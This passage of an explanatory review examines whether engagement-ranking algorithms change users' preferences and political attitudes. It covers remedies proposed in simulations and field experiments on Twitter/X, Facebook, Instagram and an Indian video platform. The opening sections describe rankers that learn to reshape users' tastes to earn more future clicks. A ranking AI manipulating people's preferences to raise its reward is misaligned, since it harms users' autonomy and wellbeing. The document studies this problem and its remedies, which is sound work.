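The simplest remedy is to keep rankers myopic. This removes the reward for showing the crime serial in the five-day example, but it does nothing about side effects, and selecting among versions of the ranker can bring the incentive back.

Krueger and colleagues tried to block that route with "context swapping", which moves learners between copies of the environment so that none stays to benefit from the changes it made. The equivalent in an A/B test would be to reassign users to versions every day. If version 2 led Ines to like serials, version 1 would often get the extra clicks. In the two simple tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly its ordinary level, although cooperation still reached 20 percent in some runs with small populations. It did not work in the news simulation. Daily reassignment would also make it harder for a company to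 detect harm that one version causes slowly.

Other proposals change what the ranker is rewarded for. Tom Everitt and colleagues suggest scoring recommendations by the preferences a user would have had without the system. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues suggest an objective that leaves out any reward a ranker gains through changed preferences. Under that objective, the crime serial would count as 5 × 0.4 = 2 expected clicks and rank below the cookery series. The ranker could still change Ines's tastes, but it would get no reward for doing so.

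Both proposals require a model of preferences that separates the ranker's effects from other influences, which Kasirzadeh and Evans point out is difficult. If someone becomes interested in politics for reasons unrelated to the feed, a ranker that relies on their old preferences will keep withholding political articles. But a ranker that updates on new clicks may be counting a change that it caused. They suggest combining several models. The model of the user's interests would stay myopic, while models for other groups, such as creators, could plan further ahead.

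### What people want their preferences to become

Ashton and Franklin object that these remedies leave out what users think of their own preferences. People have meta-preferences, or preferences about their preferences. Someone may enjoy a film and wish they didn't. One of the researchers dislikes mushrooms but wants to like them, so as not to miss out on dishes that contain them. People also care how their tastes change, and may welcome a change that comes from study but not the same change produced by manipulation.

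A random feed is a poor baseline for judging which preference changes are harmful. Suppose Ines wants to develop a taste for opera. A ranker that introduced her to it gradually could be doing what she hopes for, but a penalty based on natural preference shifts would count against it if random videos would never have had that effect. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalize some harmless changes, because it treats only a short list of changes as safe. They defend this as cautious, since a ranker that keeps preference changes close to those on the list is less likely to lead people to preferences they would have hated.

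Ashton and Franklin would prefer a system that consults users. It could show them what it has inferred about their tastes, let them correct it, and request consent before showing something likely to change those tastes, much as film ratings warn viewers about content. Facebook's typed requests, announced in October 2026, offer a limited version of this. A user who keeps clicking on celebrity gossip can ask for less of it, which gives the ranker information that clicks alone would not.

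Consent to a change in taste is harder to get, because the platform would first have to predict the change, which is the same estimation problem Carroll and colleagues face. Ashton and Franklin also concede that a ranker might change people's meta-preferences, meaning their preferences about what to prefer. If a company rewarded its ranker for users' approval over many months, the ranker would score highest with users who had come to approve of whatever the feed did.

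## Evidence that feeds change behaviour and preferences

In the simulations, what a feed shows people changes what they like because the experimenters built that effect in. People often cite studies of real users as proof of the same effect when those studies show something weaker. Suppose a video app starts showing Ines clips of runners quarrelling. She may watch them to the end and stay on the app longer, yet say, if asked, that she would rather not see them. The feed has lastingly changed her preferences only if she looks for such clips a year later on an app that has never recommended them. Her viewing figures from the first app cannot show whether she would.

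### What people see

The best evidence on what ranking shows people comes from an audit of Twitter. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) recruited 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranked feed would have shown each person. The researchers also used Twitter's API to fetch the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed, which is what a chronological feed would have shown. Participants then rated all the tweets, with the two feeds mixed together in random order.

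The table gives the difference between the feeds in standard deviations, which measure how much the ratings of chronological tweets vary. If ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.24 would mean that about 59 percent of the ranked tweets were rated above the average chronological tweet, compared with 50 percent if the feeds didn't differ.

| What participants rated | Ranked feed minus chronological feed |
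|---|---|
| How partisan the tweet is (political tweets) | +0.24 |
| Author's hostility to the reader's opposing side (political tweets) | +0.24 |
| Author's anger | +0.47 |
| Reader's anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's feelings about the opposing side (political tweets) | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side (political tweets) | +0.08 |

In this study, Twitter's ranked tweets made users feel worse about their political opponents. Users also reported more sadness and anxiety, but slightly more happiness too, so the common summary that the ranking made users feel worse is imprecise. Among political tweets alone, the gap in the tweet author's anger reached 0.75.

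Ranked feeds include tweets from accounts the user doesn't follow, so the comparison mixes the effect of reordering tweets with the effect of adding new accounts. Ranking also influences the chronological feed. Milli and colleagues point out that people tend to follow accounts the ranked feed has shown them, and that writers may have learned to write the kind of tweets it promotes. Both would make the measured difference between the feeds smaller than ranking's full effect. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole.

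### What people do on the platform

Ranking also changes how much people use an app. In Twitter's own randomized tests, people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed than with the chronological one. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also found that engagement rose when users were moved to the ranked feed.

A much larger experiment removed personalization altogether. For *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Kalra (2025) worked with an Indian short-video platform that had about 200 million users. The platform gave a random 2 million of them a feed of randomly picked posts, while 6 million others kept the usual ranked feed. Over a month, the random feed reduced time on the platform by 35 percent, and by about five minutes a day among active users of Hindi content.

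Switching to random posts is one action the firm can take, so its performative power over daily viewing time in the Hindi group is at least about five minutes. Some of that time probably moved to other apps, since the users whose activity fell most reported spending more time on them.

### What people say they want

Economists usually trust what people choose (their revealed preferences) over what they say they want (their stated preferences), because stating a preference takes little effort and often fails to predict behaviour. Engagement-based rankers also rely on revealed preferences, which leaves open whether people would ask for the same feed if they chose it deliberately.

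For each tweet, Milli and colleagues asked participants whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Participants rated the ranked tweets slightly higher than the chronological ones overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated the ranked political tweets lower, by 0.18 standard deviations. On average, then, engagement conflicted with participants' stated wishes in only part of the feed.

The researchers then built a third feed from the same twenty or so tweets, scoring each 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user did not, and keeping the top ten. This feed contained less anger and partisanship than Twitter's. But nearly all of the reduction in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the user's opponents and attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the opponents stayed about as common. Ranking tweets by what users say they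 want may therefore give them a feed that flatters them.

Personal values offer another way to measure what people want. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) is the study of 715 X users that Stanford HAI described. In September and October 2024, a browser extension collected each participant's "For You" feed and the posts by accounts they followed. A language model trained on human judgments rated how strongly each post expressed each of the 19 values. From these ratings, the researchers estimated each value's amplification, which is how much expressing that value raised or lowered a followed account's chance of getting a post into the "For You" feed.

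They then compared each person's ranking of the 19 values with several other rankings. A correlation of 1 means that two rankings match, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one is the reverse of the other.

| Ranking compared with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values in posts by accounts they follow | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Values the feed amplifies | −0.229 | −0.041 |
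| Values the feed amplifies (replication) | −0.199 | 0.037 |
| Values users believe the feed amplifies | 0.031 | 0.162 |
| Values in posts they like | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Values in posts they repost | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Values in posts they reply to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

Across all participants, the correlation between their own values and the amplified ones was weak (−0.150), although the sample was large enough to rule out chance. Among Republicans, the correlation was close to zero and changed sign in the replication.

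These figures don't show that X's ranker learned what each person objects to. The researchers estimated amplification with a model fitted across participants. In that model, X favoured posts about tradition, societal security and obeying rules, and played down posts about caring and concern for others. A general bias like this would produce a negative correlation for anyone who ranks caring above tradition, even without personalization.

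Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies help explain the mismatch. People like and repost what agrees with their values, but they also reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8 percent of the engagement the researchers recorded, but X's 2023 code weighted a predicted reply 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. If Democrats on X often argue with posts they dislike, a ranker that learns from their replies will show them more such posts, which will draw more replies.

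The data fit this account, but they are limited. The researchers had 961 usable likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, so a 6.8 percent share would be about 65 replies. They did not test the loop experimentally, but they recommend doing so. X has since cut the weight on replies. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, conceded that predicted replies had been the largest contributor to ragebait. He said that boosting predicted replies for friends' posts had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. His claim would support the researchers' explanation if it is right, but X has not published the test behind it.

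*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* adds a reason to take stated wishes seriously. It reports an experiment comparing recommendations based on what people actually want with recommendations based on what they would ideally want, and illustrates the result with a reader torn between a sensational opinion piece and even-handed reporting. If the service recommends the opinion piece, she is more likely to give in and enjoys reading it more, but if it recommends the reporting, she feels better off and is more willing to use the service again. She has both preferences from the start, and the recommendation affects which one she acts on.

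### Habit and self-control

Using an app can make people want to use it more. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, tested this with about 2,000 American adults, measuring their phone time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They offered a random group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. The group cut its use by 56 minutes a day, or 39 percent. In the three weeks after the payments ended, it still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the other participants, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes less. If use were not habit-forming, the gap should have closed when the payments ended.

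Allcott and colleagues also gave a random group a tool for setting daily limits on their own apps. Although participants weren't paid to use it, 78 percent set limits that constrained their use, and average use fell by 22 minutes a day over twelve weeks. This is evidence of a self-control problem, meaning that people use the apps more than they would choose to in advance. Habit makes the problem worse, because more use today raises demand tomorrow. With this effect included in their model, the researchers estimate that self-control problems account for 48 minutes a day, or 31 percent of use. The estimate depends on assumptions about how demand responds and how habits fade, and the participants were volunteers in the early months of the pandemic.

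These experiments changed how long people used the apps without changing the ranking, but they can still give a rough idea of what ranking might do through habit. Suppose a better ranker adds 10 minutes a day to someone's use for three weeks, and habits grow in the same proportion as they shrank in the experiment. After the platform withdraws the ranker, daily use would stay about 10 × 19/56 = 3.4 minutes higher for three weeks, and about 2.1 minutes higher for the next three. A myopic ranker could cause this lingering effect. But Ines could open the app more often out of habit without any change in which videos she likes.

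### Looking for lasting changes in taste

A direct test would randomly assign people to different rankers for several months. It would then offer everyone the same list of videos outside the feed and check whether the groups chose differently, immediately and some weeks later. The list must be the same for everyone because a ranker that has learned more about Ines will get more clicks from her even if her tastes haven't changed.

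A field experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms shows how hard it is to tell changes in behaviour from changes in preferences. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a campaign in which 28 celebrities recorded short videos telling people to go to bed. For a week in 2022, the platform raised the scores of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10 percent of users. Each user could be shown a boosted video at most once, and about 18 percent of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2 percent of the control group.

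Late-night use rose by 14.75 percent and overall use by 2.18 percent, and the increase lasted for weeks after the campaign ended. Luo and colleagues argue that the ranker had been showing some users too little celebrity content, so it had little data showing that they liked it. The campaign showed them more, their responses entered the ranker's data, and the ranker kept recommending celebrities after the boost ended. On this account, the increase lasted because the ranker's estimates changed, without any change in users' tastes.

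The account is plausible, particularly since one clip of under thirty seconds seems unlikely to create a new taste. But more celebrity videos followed that clip, and those could have created one. The researchers' model predicts the largest effects among users whose feeds had left the most to learn about them. Users who had seen few celebrity videos also had the most room to acquire a taste for them, so that pattern would not rule out a change in preferences. Offering everyone the same videos outside the feed might have ruled it out.

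Other evidence on lasting change is suggestive. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) covers research on nudging people toward unfamiliar genres, including an experiment by Alves and colleagues on a book app, and mentions a residual change in users' profiles. A profile is the software's record of someone's choices, so it can change without their tastes changing, for example when they discover something they would always have enjoyed. In the X experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, changes in which accounts people followed outlasted the ranked feed, but a follow stays in place until someone undoes it. Simulations give clearer results. In *SimUSER* (2025), a recommender showed only action and horror films to 50 users simulated by language models, and they came to rate those genres higher. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about how people behave, including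 the idea that familiarity breeds liking, so a simulation that reproduces this effect is weak evidence about people.

### Existing tastes as a rival explanation

Most of these findings are consistent with feeds never changing anyone's preferences. A ranker could raise engagement by finding tastes people already have, including ones they wouldn't admit to in a survey, or by reaching them at weak moments. Recommendations can also inform people, which can change what they choose without changing their tastes. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2022), which reports an experiment on the film site MovieLens, separates two ways this can happen: a recommendation can make someone consider a film, and it can tell them something about whether they would enjoy it.

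Kalra makes the strongest case that users' tastes are fixed. She studied "toxic" posts, mostly abuse of India's Muslim minority. Under the random feed, people saw 27 percent fewer of these posts but shared only 20 percent fewer, and they were 18 percent more likely to share a toxic post they saw. She concludes that people who want such posts seek them out when the feed stops supplying them. Users who had seen very few toxic posts before saw more under the random feed but did not share more.

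That last result is a weak test of whether exposure creates a taste, because the increase was only from about 10 toxic posts to 13 over a month. Kalra's model also assumes that users' preferences are fixed, so its good fit to the data can't establish that they are. And users had already been using a personalized feed when she first measured their tastes. If that feed had helped to form their interest in toxic posts, a month of random posts might be too short to undo it.

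*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023) compares bots that replay real users' viewing with bots that follow only the recommendations. For heavily partisan users, the recommendations led to more moderate videos than the users had watched themselves. This is evidence against the idea that YouTube was pushing those users towards more partisan videos than they wanted at the time, but it doesn't show how they came to want partisan videos.

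The rival explanation matters more for the claim that ranking systems reshape people than for the claim that they have large influence. Five minutes a day is still an influence on what people do, even if all of that time satisfies a craving they already had.

### The distance from the simulations

The simulated shifts were far larger and more specific than anything these studies measured. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, exposure could nearly double a partisan's click probability, and in Carroll and colleagues', the long-horizon ranker led simulated users to choose items that were worthless by their original preferences. The Twitter audit recorded reactions to about twenty tweets at one sitting, and the Indian experiment lasted a month. The payments in the addiction study still had a visible effect six weeks later, but only on minutes of use.

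The simulations also suggest that rewarding a ranker for later engagement causes it to learn to change people. Comparing a ranked feed with a chronological or random one cannot test this, because a ranker trained only on the next response could have produced every difference these experiments found. To test it, a platform would have to randomly assign some users to a ranker trained on the next response and others to one trained on months of engagement, then compare what the two groups choose when neither ranker selects what they see.

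## Evidence on political attitudes and polarization

Experiments on politics have come closer than experiments on taste to measuring changes in people rather than in their feeds. Researchers have randomly altered what people see for weeks or months, then asked everyone the same survey questions. The answers don't depend on what a ranker has learned about each person, so a difference between the groups is a difference in what people think, or at least say they think.

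Public debate often mixes the claims that feeds shift some political opinions, that they make supporters of rival parties more hostile to each other, and that they caused whole countries to polarize. Evidence for one claim does not necessarily support the others. For example, a voter may come to care more about immigration without disliking the other party more.

Researchers usually measure hostility by asking people to rate each political side on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Affective polarization is the gap between a person's rating of their own side and their rating of the other. Someone who rates their own side 75 and the other side 25 has a gap of 50 degrees.

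### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Around the 2020 US presidential election, academics and Meta employees jointly ran several experiments on Facebook and Instagram. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved a random group of consenting users from the ranked feed to a chronological one. These users spent much less time on both platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, but fewer uncivil posts on Facebook. Their political attitudes and polarization did not detectably change.

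Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested the theory that people grow more extreme because they mostly see posts from their own side. They first found that the median American user got 50.4 percent of what they saw on Facebook from friends, pages and groups that shared their political leaning, and 14.7 percent from the opposing side. Only about a fifth of users got more than three quarters from their own side.

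The experiment covered 23,377 users and ran for three months, from 24 September to 23 December. For a random half of them, Facebook lowered the ranking of all posts from like-minded sources, including nonpolitical posts. The share of posts from like-minded sources fell to 36.2 percent, compared with 53.7 percent in the control group. More of the replacement posts came from politically neutral sources than from opponents.

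Nyhan and colleagues then compared the groups on eight measures, including affective polarization, extremity of views and belief in false claims. Seven of the eight differences were no larger than 0.03 standard deviations. The eighth, on voting and opinions of candidates, was 0.056 in the direction of more partisan answers but was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 or more on every measure. They also tested 272 effects within subgroups, such as people with strong views, and none was significant after the same correction.

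One explanation is that Facebook users see little politics. Political posts made up 6.9 percent of the median user's feed. With the altered ranking, the average participant saw about 92 like-minded posts a day instead of 143. If 7 percent of the 51 removed posts were political, the experiment took away fewer than four political posts a day. Participants also partly made up for the change by responding more often to the like-minded posts they still saw.

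Other experiments in the project removed reshared posts or political advertisements. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of the whole series as robust null effects on political attitudes.

### Meta's emergency measures

Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues criticized the chronological-feed experiment in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024). They argued that Meta had temporarily changed Facebook's ranking after the election to limit false claims of voter fraud, which reduced the misinformation seen by the control group, who used the ranked feed. Readers could therefore wrongly conclude that Facebook's ranking normally shows people less misinformation than a chronological feed would. Guess and colleagues stood by their results.

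Random assignment still makes the experiment a fair comparison of the two feeds as they ran that autumn, but the experiment cannot show how the chronological feed would have compared with Facebook's ranking in an ordinary month. The criticism therefore weakens the finding about untrustworthy sources more than the finding about attitudes, although a ranked feed with more misinformation might have affected attitudes more.

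A separate worry is that the academics could test only changes that Meta was willing to make. The lead academics did, however, have the final say over the analysis, and Meta could not block publication.

The participants had also used ranked feeds for years before the experiment began. Nyhan and colleagues say that their design cannot capture the effects of that earlier use, and that reducing exposure to like-minded posts might lower polarization less than increasing exposure would raise it. But they checked whether the effects differed between people who had joined Facebook earlier and later, and found no difference.

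### Switching X's ranking on and off

Gauthier and colleagues designed their X experiment to study people who had not been using the ranked feed. They recruited active American users through the survey company YouGov in July 2023. Of the 4,965 people who completed the study, about three quarters had been using the ranked "For You" feed, which is X's default, and the rest had chosen the chronological "Following" feed. The researchers, working without X's involvement, randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for an average of seven weeks.

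This produced two experiments, one with the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed and one with the 3,759 who started on the ranked feed. In each, some people switched to the other feed and the rest stayed. The table gives the effect of switching in percentage points, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets. Intervals calculated this way would contain the true effect in 95 percent of repeated experiments.

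| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 (0.7 to 8.7) | +0.9 |
| Calls the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 (0.8 to 10.2) | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 (1.8 to 13.0) | −0.8 |
| Follows at least one conservative account | +3.7 (0.5 to 7.0) | +0.2 |
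| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 (0.7 to 9.7) | −1.6 |

Switching off the algorithmic feed had no statistically significant effects. The comparison groups people by the feed the researchers assigned them, whether or not they kept to it. About 85 percent said they used it most or all of the time.

Gauthier and colleagues also combined all the questions on policy and current news into one index. Switching the ranking on moved the index 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (0.04 to 0.21). If opinions followed a bell curve, that shift would move someone from the middle of the sample to about the 55th percentile.

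Switching the ranking off changed the index by 0.017. If this had reversed the effect of switching it on, the change would have been −0.12. The reported estimate and p-value imply an interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06, which excludes −0.12. The asymmetry is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, and it cannot be due to a shortage of participants, since the group that started on the ranked feed was three times as large.

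Feelings about the parties did not change in either direction. The effect on a combined measure of partisanship and affective polarization was −0.004 for switching on and 0.002 for switching off. Democrats' opinions on the issues also barely changed. The shift in opinions seems to have come from Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to test this reliably.

A browser extension recorded the posts that each feed showed to a subset of participants. Conservative posts made up about 17 percent of the ranked feed and 15 percent of the chronological one, a tilt that other researchers had found before Elon Musk bought the company. The feeds differed more in their sources. News organizations supplied 11 percent of posts in the ranked feed, compared with 27 percent in the chronological feed, while political activists supplied 27 percent of the ranked feed and 22 percent of the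 chronological one.

Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), thinks the change in attitudes may be a side effect of ranking for engagement. In his view, X promoted the political posts that drew the most response, and in the United States in 2023 these were more often conservative. The same software might push opinion the other way in another country. The experiment does not establish why the ranking favoured the posts it did.

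### How following accounts could make the effect last

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people start following while the ranking is on. The ranked feed shows people posts from accounts they don't follow, and they begin to follow some of those accounts. A chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, so people keep seeing posts from the new accounts after the ranking is turned off.

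Suppose Ines discovers an activist through the ranked feed and follows him, and he posts ten times a day. If she then switches to the chronological feed, she will stop discovering new accounts through the ranking, but she will still get all ten of his daily posts because she follows him.

The data on followed accounts fit this explanation. About 12 percent of the people who switched the ranking on followed a conservative account at the end of the study, compared with 8 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The increase was clearest for conservative activists. The researchers also worked out what each person's chronological feed would have contained. For people who had switched the ranking on, the share of posts by conservative accounts would have been 9 percentage points higher (2.6 to 15.5), an increase of 60 percent. People who switched the ranking off did not measurably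 change whom they followed.

The explanation still rests on a comparison between different people, because nobody in the experiment switched the ranking on and then off again. Those who started on the chronological feed had chosen it, and they were slightly older, more often white, more often college-educated, and more likely to use X for serious news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the data so that the two groups matched on such characteristics, and the asymmetry remained. But they warn that the groups may differ in ways they did not observe. For example, someone who dislikes having software choose for them might both seek out the chronological feed and react more strongly to losing it.

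A cleaner test would randomly assign new users of a platform to a chronological feed, a ranked feed, or a ranked feed that becomes chronological halfway through. If the effect persists through the accounts people follow, users whose feed changed should end up with opinions similar to those of users who kept the ranked feed, and clearing their followed accounts at the changeover should weaken the effect.

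The asymmetry also makes the Meta results harder to interpret. A three-month break from Facebook's ranking might have no visible effect because years of ranking had already shaped whom people followed and what they thought, or because the ranking had never influenced anyone's politics. An experiment that only switches the ranking off cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

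X's ranked and chronological feeds differ in many ways. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed exposure to only one kind of content. Their study ran in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 American X users who identified as Democrats or Republicans, and *Science* published it in 2025.

A browser extension intercepted each person's "For You" feed and sent it to a language model. The model checked political posts for eight features, including animosity toward the other party, support for partisan violence, and opposition to cooperation between the parties. The researchers classified a post as hostile if it had at least four. Such posts made up 10.6 percent of what participants saw before the experiment changed their feeds.

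After three ordinary days, the extension changed the feeds for seven days. In one experiment, with 727 people, it moved hostile posts far down the feeds of a random half. In the other, with 529 people, it added hostile posts that agreed with the user's politics. The day after the experiment ended, participants rated their feelings toward the other party:

| Change to the feed | Warmth toward the other party, after the experiment | Warmth, in surveys within the feed |
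|---|---|---|
| Fewer hostile posts | +2.11 degrees (0.15 to 4.06) | +3.24 degrees (1.21 to 5.27) |
| More hostile posts | −2.48 degrees (−4.79 to −0.17) | −2.56 degrees (−4.53 to −0.59) |

The intervals for the final survey nearly reach zero, so the true effects could be anywhere from tiny to around 4 degrees. The main reason for confidence in the result is that opposite changes to the feed had opposite effects, among both Democrats and Republicans. Most participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they were probably not giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

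The extension cut exposure to hostile posts by 91 percent in one experiment and raised it by 23 percent in the other, yet feelings changed by about the same amount. Adding hostile posts may therefore have a larger effect per post than moving them down the feed, though the intervals are too wide to settle this. Nyhan and colleagues suspected that the same might be true of like-minded posts.

While people were reading their feeds, their anger and sadness also rose and fell with the number of hostile posts, by about 4 to 5 points on a 100-point scale, but the final survey showed no significant differences in emotion. Piccardi and colleagues compare the change in feelings about the other party to about three years of the long-run rise in American polarization. That rise has persisted for decades, whereas nobody has tested whether the change in the experiment lasts beyond the following day.

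In the researchers' 2024 analysis, the altered feeds did not significantly change how much people used X. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that in the published version, people shown fewer hostile posts spent slightly less time on X and gave fewer likes. It also says the hostile posts were removed, but Northeastern University quotes Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, as saying that they removed nothing and only changed the order.

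The experiment puts a lower bound on X's performative power over partisan feeling, because it shows that X could make at least one change to its ranking that would move users' warmth toward the other party by roughly 2 degrees on average. It does not establish that X's own ranking makes people more hostile than they would be without it. In the Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues, the ranked feed did contain more hostility toward opponents. Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but that hostile political posts drew no more engagement than moderate ones. Ranking by engagement may therefore spread hostility mainly because it promotes political posts in general.

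### Six months with other rankings

Stray and colleagues used the same technique for much longer. From September 2024 to February 2025, their browser extension altered what 9,386 Americans saw on Facebook, X and Reddit when they used a computer. A control group kept the platforms' own rankings. Everyone else got one of five alternatives, three of which came from a competition among researchers:

- One moved up "bridging" posts, which show qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
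- Another moved up bridging posts and also moved down insults and outrage.
- The third replaced political posts with ones that challenge stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans.
- The fourth replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected supporters of both parties to value.
- The last added news from a list of credible outlets with varied politics.

Taken together, the five rankings lowered an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations (p < 0.05). The gap on the feeling thermometer shrank by about 1.5 degrees, because people grew warmer toward the other side and cooler toward their own. Each of the five rankings lowered the index, but the effect was statistically significant only for the one that moved outrage down (0.042) and the one that added news (0.044).

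This effect is small and slightly fragile. Stray and colleagues found significant changes in three of their ten main outcomes. If the rankings had no effect on anything, ten independent tests at the 5 percent level would produce at least one significant result about 40 percent of the time. Many participants also stopped answering surveys, with responses falling from 5,700 just before the election to 3,739 just before the inauguration, although the researchers found no sign that dropout rates differed between groups. In its favour, the effect is close to the 2.1 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found, and to a reduction of just under 1 degree in an earlier experiment that asked people to subscribe to news outlets from the other political side.

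The alternative rankings did not measurably change support for partisan violence, empathy toward opponents, well-being or knowledge of the news. People reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. They spent 0.37 minutes less a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes less on Reddit, but 0.32 minutes more on X. The increase on X is surprising if X's own ranking already maximizes time spent. Stray and colleagues conclude that a platform can sometimes reduce polarization without giving up engagement.

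### Recommended videos and closed accounts

Research on YouTube has mostly found little evidence that recommendations drive people to extremes. The experiment with counterfactual bots is consistent with those findings, but bots have no opinions, so it measured only what YouTube recommends.

In 2025, Naijia Liu and colleagues published four experiments on how video recommendations affect political opinions, with nearly 9,000 participants in total. They built a website that looked like YouTube, filled it with real YouTube videos, and made its recommendations either politically balanced or slanted. The slanted recommendations had limited effects on people's views on policy. The sessions were short and the site was unfamiliar, and Stray and colleagues caution that findings from simulated platforms may not apply to real use.

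Experiments that pay people to close their accounts have found clearer political effects. In one, economists found that closing Facebook accounts for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections made people's views on policy issues less polarized but had no clear effect on their feelings about the parties. In another, closing Facebook accounts before the 2020 election appeared to reduce support for Trump, but Gauthier and colleagues note that the result missed the significance threshold the study's researchers had set in advance.

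These experiments cannot isolate the effect of ranking, because someone who leaves Facebook also loses friends' posts, groups and advertisements, and gains time for television or newspapers.

### When one person's clicks change another person's feed

All the experiments on real platforms described so far altered only some people's feeds. In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when people's responses also change what others see.

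Participants used a small news site built for the study. They saw a ranked list of articles, clicked on one, and could then highlight it, much as they might like or share a post. Each click raised the article's popularity by 1, and a highlight added a further η. More popular articles moved up the list for the next visitor. The site could also personalize the list by giving left-wing, centrist and right-wing visitors separate rankings. In each group's ranking, a click by someone from another group counted for only 1 − λ as much. With λ = 0 everyone shared one list, and with λ = 1 the groups did not affect each other's rankings.

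Suppose a highlight counts as much as 100 clicks (η = 100). A moderate article with 60 clicks and no highlights has a popularity of 60. A more extreme article with 10 clicks and one highlight has a popularity of 110, so it appears higher. D'Ignazi and colleagues found that people with extreme views highlight more often, that people prefer articles on their own side, and that everyone tends to click on articles near the top. A few people on the far left who highlight articles can therefore determine what the moderate left reads.

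The researchers compared a site with strong personalization and a large reward for highlights to a site with neither. On the site with both features, people clicked on more extreme articles, and the articles that left-wing and right-wing visitors chose were further apart. Because the experiment changed both features together, only the researchers' simulations can separate their effects. The study measured clicks rather than opinions, so it does not show whether reading the articles changed people's views.

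### What individual randomization misses

Comparing individuals on different feeds works well only if one person's feed doesn't affect people in the other group, but in politics it often does. A user who sees a hostile post may repeat it to friends in the control group, and politicians write for an audience that includes both groups.

Suppose that people would rate the other party at 30 degrees in a world without ranked feeds. Suppose also that ranked feeds lead politicians to write angrier posts, which lowers everyone's rating by 2 degrees, whichever feed they use, and that using the ranked feed lowers a person's rating by 1 degree more. An experiment would then find ratings of 27 degrees among people on the ranked feed and 28 among people on the chronological one. That 1-degree difference would be correct, but the full effect of ranking on people who use the ranked feed would be 3 degrees.

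The complaints of European parties about Facebook's 2018 change describe an effect of this kind. Stray and colleagues expect that their results would have been larger if a whole platform had adopted one of the rankings, since politicians and journalists would have had a reason to write differently. But individual experiments may also overstate the effect of a platform-wide change. If X showed everyone more conservative posts, liberal campaigners might post more in response, which would cancel part of the shift that Gauthier and colleagues measured.

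To measure such effects, researchers would need to assign whole communities, such as cities or countries, to different rankings. Only platforms can currently do this, and they rarely publish their experiments. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) suggests that researchers could use services such as Bluesky, where outsiders can build their own feeds and moderation tools. An experiment there could change the feeds of people who know each other, though Bluesky's users may differ from Facebook's.

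### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement between the Facebook and X results may come from how much politics each feed contains. About half the posts that Gauthier and colleagues recorded on X were political, compared with about 7 percent for the median Facebook user, so the same change in ranking alters far more political reading on X. The researchers defined "political" differently, but the gap is too wide for that to explain all of it.

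Results also depend on which attitudes a study measures. Most people had held their feelings about the parties for years, but many had only recently formed a view of the investigations into Trump. This would explain why seven weeks of X's ranking changed opinions about events in the news but not feelings about the parties.

The lack of an effect on hostility in that experiment does not contradict the re-ranking studies. In one of their experiments, Piccardi and colleagues cut exposure to hostile posts by 91 percent, a much larger change than switching between X's two feeds is likely to make. Gauthier and colleagues' figures also imply an interval of roughly −0.04 to 0.03 standard deviations for the effect of switching the ranking on, which could include an effect as small as the 0.027 in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge.

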